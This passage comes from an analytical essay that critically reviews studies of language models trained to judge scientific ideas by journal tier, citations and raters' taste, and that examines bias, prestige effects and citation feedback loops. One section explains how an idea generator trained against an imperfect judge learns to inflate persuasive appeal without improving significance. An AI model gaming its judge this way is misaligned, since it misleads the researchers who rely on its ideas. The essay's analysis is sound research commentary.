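Many journals specialise, so a model may be able to predict a pitch's tier from its subject. In the psychology list, *The Journals of Gerontology Series B* is in the third tier, "fair", and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology* is in the fourth, "limited". A model could learn to place research on ageing in the third tier and research on infants in the fourth without learning to recognise good ideas. Gong and colleagues attribute the high score in psychology to the field's standardised way of writing papers, but topics could explain it just as well.

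The results in economics fit the second explanation. The exceptional tier consists of five general journals, while the two lower tiers include specialist ones such as the *Journal of Economic History* and *Agricultural Economics*. The best model correctly classified 74 per cent of the fair articles and 80 per cent of the limited ones, but only 46 per cent of those from the top five journals. In 56 of its 61 mistakes, it put a pitch in one of the top two tiers. It was good at identifying articles from specialist journals but much worse at distinguishing the very best papers from strong ones.

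Gong and colleagues reply that if surface features revealed the tier, models without fine-tuning would do better than chance. This doesn't follow, because a general-purpose model has no information about which tier the team put gerontology in, whereas a model fine-tuned on the labelled pitches can learn that it was the third. They also tested shorter pitches of 40 to 60 words. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, although a smaller model's fell from 57.5 to 33.3. But even a short pitch has to say what the research is about, so a model could still use the topic to predict the tier.

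Methods may provide another clue. The pitches left them out, according to the main text, but the instructions for writing the pitches included the methodological approach. One sample pitch gives the number of conditions in an experiment where volunteers judged job applicants who listed gaming or volleyball on their résumés, and it hints at the results. A model could learn which designs top journals favour, which might be worth knowing, but the study set out to measure judgement of untested ideas.

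Most of what the models learned was specific to the field they trained on. The four models trained on management averaged between 32.4 and 37.9 per cent in the other seven fields. The best of them got 43.5 per cent in psychology, compared with 85.5 per cent for a model trained on psychology. Some drop is natural because fields have different standards, but a general ability to recognise good ideas should carry over to other subjects.

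Gong and colleagues tested on new articles from the same journals as the training pitches. By keeping some journals out of the training data entirely, they could test whether a model recognises strong ideas or has only learned which topics go with which journals. It should do well on a strong journal it was not trained on in the first case, and badly in the second.

### Standards that move

In one experiment, the team trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the same recent pitches. It got 46.7 per cent right, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent articles. It also rated roughly 45 pitches as exceptional, when the correct number was 30.

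Gong and colleagues think that standards have risen because journals receive more submissions and accept a smaller share of them. An idea that would have got into a top journal in 2017 may now end up one tier lower. If so, the older model partly learned how much competition authors faced at the time. Rising standards are probably not the whole explanation, because the older training set was also smaller, with 3,368 pitches instead of 4,479, and fashions in topics may have changed.

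Each of these explanations is a problem for using journal tier as a measure of significance. The importance of an idea can change as people's interests change, but it doesn't fall because more people submitted papers that year. Gong and colleagues recommend retraining the models regularly, which would keep their predictions about journals accurate but would not show whether the new standards are better than the old ones.

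### Do pooled verdicts carry more signal?

The best argument for this kind of training is that the model learns from thousands of decisions. Individual reviewers agree with each other only slightly better than chance, but Gong and colleagues argue that fields as a whole sort work into tiers fairly consistently, so the record of past decisions contains a judgement that no single reviewer can put into words.

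Pooling works well if people make independent mistakes, but the evidence suggests that reviewers don't. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, the scores of two single reviewers should correlate at 0.50. If the reviewers' personal opinions were independent, averages of three reviewers should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation between the two committees was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as a good match for 0.50, but 0.50 is the prediction for one reviewer on each side. Discussion among committee members doesn't seem to explain the low correlation, since in 2021 it was about the same before discussion (0.575) as after (0.586).

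The junior researchers in the management study provide a second check. A vote among about three of them, the usual number of experts per pitch, was right 36.1 per cent of the time, and a vote among about 21 was right 40.8 per cent of the time. If each had been right 31.7 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the other tiers, a vote of 21 should have been right about half the time. So pooling helped, but much less than it would have with independent mistakes. A "mistake" here is only a disagreement with the journals, so when 21 researchers agree that a pitch from a top journal is ordinary, the benchmark can't show whether they or the journal are right.

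A journal's verdict on one article usually comes from an editor and a few reviewers, so it isn't pooled in this sense. Fine-tuning pools decisions about different articles. As with citation counts, this averages out random errors but not shared prejudices, so a model that predicts editors' decisions better than any single reviewer may do so partly because it has learned editors' prejudices. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant approaches. We would expect this bias if, as Bourdieu argued, leading scientists favour the kind of work they do well themselves.

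The fine-tuned management models agreed with one another far more than the experts did (0.50 to 0.60 on the agreement scale), but they had all learned from the same labels. They would also agree if they had all learned to count references, so their agreement doesn't show that they can recognize significant work.

Comparing the models with the experts is more informative. The experts reached a majority on 89 pitches. Their vote, a pair of fine-tuned models working together, or both were right on 77.5 per cent of these. We would expect about 77 per cent if the pair did as well on those pitches as on the full set (60.8 per cent) and its successes were independent of the experts'. Two judges who can both recognise good ideas should tend to be right about the same pitches. The models and the experts apparently weren't, which suggests that they were responding to different things, though 89 pitches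 are too few to be sure. Gong and colleagues see the same figure as a sign of how much could be gained by having people and models work together.

They propose using the models for triage, where the most confident predictions lead to quick decisions and people judge the rest. Across all fields, the models were right 94.6 per cent of the time on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Without that filter, 24 of the 39 pitches that the best management model rated exceptional came from exceptional journals. If editors adopted this system, the model's predictions would help determine which articles appeared in top journals, and those placements would become the labels for retraining it. Editors could limit this by sending a random sample of submissions to people who don't see the model's predictions, and retraining the model only on their decisions.

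## What a model trained on citation counts has learned

Citations pool more opinions than journal rank does, because anyone who later writes on a subject can cite a paper. This makes them a promising label for teaching a model what a whole field values. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used that model's choices to train a second model to propose research ideas. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they think their results suggest that AI can learn it.

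### How the judge learned

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations, added up over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of citations that paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) is the number in its second, and so on, and E is the expected value. The sum may be infinite for a paper that people never stop citing, so papers are only compared in pairs. The paper whose total is ahead in the long run has more potential impact.

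This definition is fairer to neglected work than the training data are. Suppose paper A gets 20 citations a year for three years and then none, while paper B gets 2 a year for ten years and then 30 a year. B overtakes A in its twelfth year and stays ahead, so B has more potential impact. But anyone who counts citations before then will label A the better paper.

The training data came from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time, because fields cite at different rates and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and at least 30 per cent of its own total. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

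Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn an ordinary language model into the judge. The model is given the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, with the instruction to "determine which paper has a higher citation count". During training, it wrote eight answers with reasoning for each pair. Each correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the model was adjusted to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Neither the prompt nor the reward refers to importance.

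Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model picks the item that the label ranks higher. Tong and colleagues used a strict version. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a success only if it was right both times. A model that guesses at random would score 25 per cent, and one that always picks the first paper would score zero. The smallest model went from 5.3 to 61.9 per cent, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to pick the same paper in both orders. The table shows the results for their best judge, which has 30 billion parameters and was already fairly good before training.

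| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had none of this special training, scored 81.6 per cent on the first test. That is only 1.1 percentage points below the judge, and GPT-5.4 beat the judge in computer science. So a strong model's general training already provides most of the knowledge needed to predict citations.

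These tests are easier than the hard choices that editors and funders face. In the first test, the more cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other, and at least twice as many. For the ICLR test, Tong and colleagues discarded the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest. The median gap between two papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Reviewers' scores at NeurIPS could also separate poor papers from good ones, but did almost nothing to predict which accepted papers would attract citations.

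The judge's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent on 194 pairs of papers published after the release of the model it started from, so it had not just memorised which papers were famous. However, Tong and colleagues took the citation counts for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest had been out for about a year and a half. The test therefore shows that the judge can predict early citations, but leaves long-term impact untested.

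### A common core of what?

Tong and colleagues also trained judges only on computer science papers and tested them in other fields. The 30-billion-parameter judge improved by 3.4 points in mathematics, 6.5 in physics and 7.2 in a mixed group that included economics and biology. The journal-rank models transferred poorly, but unlike a judge that compares pairs of papers, they had to learn where each field's experts had drawn the boundaries between tiers.

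One explanation is that the judge has learned what significant papers have in common across fields. Researchers in many fields build on results for similar reasons, such as that a result applies to many problems or removes an obstacle that had stopped other people. ICLR's reviewers also score papers before most of the citations arrive. If citations and reviewers' scores are both noisy measures of significance, a model that predicts both has probably learned something about what they share.

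But they may also share a common core of reception, meaning whatever makes people notice and like a paper. Fashionable subjects, bold claims and clear writing help with both reviewers and citing authors. The online attention test fits this explanation better. It used scores from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues say these scores measure attention, not scientific quality. A judge that had learned only significance could predict them this well only if public attention closely followed significance.

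This isn't conclusive, because important work often gets attention. The attention test also drew its papers from the same collection as the main citation test, so the most discussed papers may also have been the most cited. Testing the judge on pairs in which the more discussed paper has fewer citations would show whether its choices follow discussion or citations.

In one example that Tong and colleagues print, the judge correctly picked a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data. Its stated reason was that such algorithms last, while methods of generating data change quickly. That is a sensible argument about usefulness, but its reasoning also included "citation momentum" and the assumption that both papers would be well received. These were relevant because the question was about citations. Asking the judge which paper is more important, on the same pairs,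 would show whether it distinguishes importance from citations.

Tong and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations by testing the judges on 541 pairs of papers from the same computer science professor and 245 pairs close in topic. The two main judges still gained between 8.3 and 11.8 points from training. That is a big drop for the smaller one, which had gained 19.2 points on the main test, though these pairs also differed from the main test's pairs in other ways. So the judges aren't relying entirely on broad topics or on recognising a famous laboratory's subjects. Two papers on one topic can still differ in how fashionable their methods are or how well they are written.

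Style can strongly affect the scores that models give papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two language models rate 73,489 health and life sciences articles. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, "we" was the word most strongly associated with high scores. It appeared in 55.5 per cent of the higher-scoring titles and abstracts and 39.1 per cent of the lower-scoring ones. GPT-OSS-120B also gave higher scores to work on viruses and genes than to surveys and studies of students. Better researchers may write "we" more often, and human experts in a British assessment also gave higher scores to articles in the first person. But the two models favoured different topics, so at least one of them must be biased.

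Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Newborn to Impact*, tried to separate the effect of a paper's venue from that of its other features. Their program first estimates how much early exposure a paper will get, partly from the journal or conference. It then predicts citations from that estimate and the paper's features other than venue. This reduced prediction errors by around 13 per cent. But those features include the authors' reputations and the topic's popularity, so removing the venue's effect doesn't leave a measure of significance either.

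### Tests that don't use credit

ICLR scores and online attention are forms of recognition, so predicting them doesn't pass the prediction test, just as the Coles' visibility scores didn't. To pass, a judge would need to predict something like which methods work when other researchers use them.

It would also have to do so before anyone knows the results, since that is when researchers choose their projects. *TastyBench*, an early research update that Parv Mahajan and two co-authors posted in December 2025, suggests that this is much harder. It measures taste by how quickly a paper collects citations, which leading models were quite bad at predicting from summaries. Under one set of instructions, the summaries had to leave out anything that depended on the results and describe benefits as hypothetical. Tong and colleagues' judge read the real abstracts, which often say how well a method worked.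 Their pairs also had wide citation gaps, and the general-purpose models they tested were newer, so seeing the results may not fully explain the difference. They could check how much it matters by removing the results from their abstracts and rerunning the test.

Models also have trouble judging proposals when the label is expert judgement, which is closer to significance than citations are. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. On the 92 pairs where the researchers felt strongly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human expert. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is only about two standard errors above chance.

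A reader commenting on *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, a discussion of TastyBench, proposes testing research taste against experimental outcomes. A model whose training ended just after the release of DiffPure, a method of defending AI systems against attack, would propose a way to defeat that defence, and researchers would compare its proposal with DiffAttack, a later method that succeeded. The reader also suggests giving people the same task, to see how good human taste is. This would be a real improvement on citations, though a model that proposed an equally good attack nobody had tried would get a low score.

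The divergence test needs cases in which credit and significance differed. Tong and colleagues' tests include no scooped pairs like those from the protein races, and their rules for choosing pairs would exclude most of them. In the race between Irvine and Leiden, the winner led by 25 per cent of its own citations, so the pair would not have qualified even for training. The average gap in Hill and Stein's races is even smaller, at 21 per cent. These rules sensibly remove noise, but they also remove the pairs that would best show whether the judge can recognise equally good work.

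Delayed recognition is harder to test. Tong and colleagues accept that some papers get few citations at first and become influential later, and they suggest modelling how citations change over time. But a test on historical examples such as Mendel's work would be unfair, because a modern language model's training data includes its later recognition. A fair test would need papers that became influential after the model's release, or a model trained only on text from before the papers were recognized.

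### Changing only the prestige

Tong and colleagues' judge passes the prestige test automatically, because its input doesn't include names or journals. But fame had already affected the citation counts it learned from. The professor test makes it less likely that the judge only learned to recognise the subjects that famous laboratories study, at least in computer science.

Many other tools do show a language model who wrote a paper. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 research questions on computer science. They gave eight models each question with ten papers, and asked which paper best addressed it. Each paper came with its abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' names, institutions and h-indices. (A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)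 The researchers then swapped these credentials between high- and low-prestige papers without changing the titles or abstracts.

The models changed their recommendation in 39.2 per cent of cases, ranging from 22.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 63.2 per cent for Llama 3.1, a much smaller model. Jinadu and colleagues attribute every change to the credentials, but they ran the models on default settings, which usually involve some randomness. A model might sometimes change its answer even if it were given the same list twice.

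The kinds of paper that the models recommended are better evidence. The most prestigious papers made up 30 per cent of each list. They received 52.1 per cent of the recommendations when shown with their own credentials, but only 32.5 per cent after the swap. The share for the least prestigious papers rose from 11.8 to 20.2 per cent. Randomness alone wouldn't shift recommendations so consistently from one group to the other.

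Prestige clearly affects the recommendations, but the models didn't always favour the more prestigious paper. After the swap, only 40.9 per cent of the changes in recommendation moved towards a paper with more authority. When Jinadu and colleagues instead gave middling papers elite credentials, the share was 68.2 per cent. But the credentials helped those papers only a little. The models recommended them 27.1 per cent of the time, against 25.6 per cent expected by chance.

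Telling the models to ignore prestige helped less than their explanations suggested. Under a strong instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned authority fell from 31.6 to 7.6 per cent, while the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell only from 44.2 to 31.4 per cent. Reading a model's reasons is therefore a poor way to check it for this bias. A milder instruction appeared to make the three leading commercial models slightly worse.

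According to Jinadu and colleagues, Daniele Barolo and others found that language models asked to name leading physicists favour senior, highly cited ones. They also report that *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit by Howell and others, found that authors' institutions influenced language models' peer reviews. In Jinadu and colleagues' own pilot study, institutions had almost no effect and the venue mattered most. A reviewing model may rely more on the institution when it is shown no venue or h-index.

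In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) changed only the cited authors' apparent gender. He replaced the author names on works cited by 660 articles from 22 fields with invented male or female names, then asked four models to choose the most relevant references. GPT-4o favoured male names when one gender outnumbered the other, but none of the models showed a significant preference when the numbers were equal. These are older models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

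Models also choose references without being given a list. In a study by Andres Algaba and colleagues, which He summarises, models that wrote reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers, recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues. Jinadu and colleagues describe the preference for highly cited work as stronger than people's. The evidence in *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is less consistent. They say in the abstract that models tend to recommend papers with more citations, but they report in the results that the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on their list of important papers. The comparison was demanding because they had compiled that list partly by citation count.

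### Whose taste?

Tong and colleagues want to learn a community's taste, but a model can also learn one person's. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 machine-written ideas in response to 400 real research requests. Three language models and two PhD researchers rated them all. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores outputs to help train another model. They then tested how well each reward model predicted every rater's preferences between pairs of ideas.

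| Rater to predict | Trained on GPT-5.6 Terra | Trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77% | 76% | 77% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84% | 92% | 91% | 71% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 91% | 92% | 72% | 60% |
| PhD 1 | 67% | 60% | 54% | 77% | 75% |
| PhD 2 | 62% | 53% | 46% | 75% | 80% |

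A reward model trained on one language model's ratings predicted another language model's preferences 76 to 91 per cent of the time, but it predicted two people's preferences only 46 to 67 per cent of the time. A model trained on either person predicted the other about 75 per cent of the time, so the people's preferences were partly predictable, and they seem to share some that the language models don't.

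The comparison isn't entirely fair. The reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review, and the others weren't. The language models scored each idea on a shared list of criteria, while the two people just said how much they liked it. Both differences could make language models look more alike and less like people. Two people also can't represent researchers in general.

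Even so, the result is a problem for the second half of Tong and colleagues' study, because only language models rated the ideas there.

### Writing ideas to please a judge

To train their idea generator, Tong and colleagues gave it the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and had it write eight follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas. An idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won, so an idea that beat five others got 5/7, or 0.71.

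The average reward in such a tournament is always 0.5 because every comparison has one winner and one loser, so eight bad ideas earn as much in total as eight brilliant ones. The generator learns what the judge prefers, but nobody can tell from the rewards whether its ideas are getting better.

After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu decided the winners by majority vote. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator using a judge that had not been trained on citations, it still won 73.0 per cent. So most of the improvement came from training the generator on a language model's judgments, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 points.

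Like the judge, the three evaluators predicted which idea would get more citations. Tong and colleagues defend this by showing that the evaluators' vote was right for 84.4 per cent of pairs of real abstracts in the main test. But real abstracts describe finished work, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the generated ideas, so the evaluation may not reflect their potential impact.

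Training a generator against an imperfect judge makes the judge's errors worse. Suppose the judge's score is significance plus appeal, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of eight ideas then raises each by about 1.0 on average. But appeal is easier to vary, since a generator can change its wording or choose a more fashionable topic without producing a better idea. If appeal has a standard deviation of 3, picking the best of eight raises appeal by about 4.1 and significance by only 0.45, less than half as much as before, even though the total score rises much more.

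Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this. Another model rewrote each idea in plain language before it was scored, so that persuasive wording wouldn't earn a higher reward. A separate quality judge penalised ideas that repackaged earlier work, misrepresented it or presented hoped-for results as facts. GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full system's ideas to those from a version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, even though that version's generator had still trained on Terra's taste. Removing the rewriting mattered less, with the full system preferred in 45 of 76 comparisons. Both results depend on a language model's judgments, but they suggest that a taste score alone is a poor training target.

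Even an accurate judge could send too many people to the same problem. Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out because they know how crowded each method is, but the judge compares ideas without information about how many people are working on each. If a thousand laboratories used the same generator, they could all get much the same advice, and each would be pursuing an idea whose citations were predicted as if the others weren't pursuing it too.

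Personal reward models might spread researchers out more, if their tastes differ. There is little evidence yet that people like the results. The two PhD researchers preferred ideas from their own generators to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons. That could easily be chance, and GPT-4.1 was an old model by then.

### When models supply the citations

The judge learned from citations that mostly came from people. If AI systems write more of the papers, or choose more of the references in papers by people, the systems' preferences will affect the citation counts used to train later judges.

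An invented example shows how this could exaggerate a fashion. Suppose papers on two topics are equally significant, but human authors give 60 per cent of their citations to the fashionable one. Citations in AI-written papers follow the previous year's pattern with the odds squared, so 60:40 becomes 36:16, or about 69 per cent. If half of all citations come from AI-written papers, the fashionable topic's share rises to 65 per cent in the first year and 68 in the second, and eventually settles at 75, even though human authors still give it 60. If every citation came from AI-written papers, the share would approach 100 per cent.

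Algaba's results suggest that models exaggerate the preference for highly cited work, though the squaring shouldn't be taken literally. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) also reports evidence of a "citation monoculture" across language models. If different companies' models favour the same papers, switching between them won't correct the bias.

AI citations could also remove some human distortions. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared citation sentences written by people with ones language models wrote for the same place in a paper. People tend to cite researchers they are socially close to, and the models did this less. The models' other biases depended on the purpose of the citation and weren't just a general preference for popular papers. Tian and colleagues found no evidence that models disproportionately recommend scholars who are male, white or from developed countries, though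 they had expected to.

The models in *Citing Less Critically* also softened criticism. This wouldn't change citation counts, because a citation that attacks a paper adds as much credit as one that supports it. But a better measure might separate citations that rely on a result from those that dispute it, and the two would be harder to tell apart if AI-written papers softened all their criticism.

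If researchers and AI systems both followed the preferences of a judge trained on citations, its predictions would come true more often. The same would be true of the journal-rank models' predictions if editors relied on them. Excluding citations that an AI system suggested would help, but only if authors identified them.
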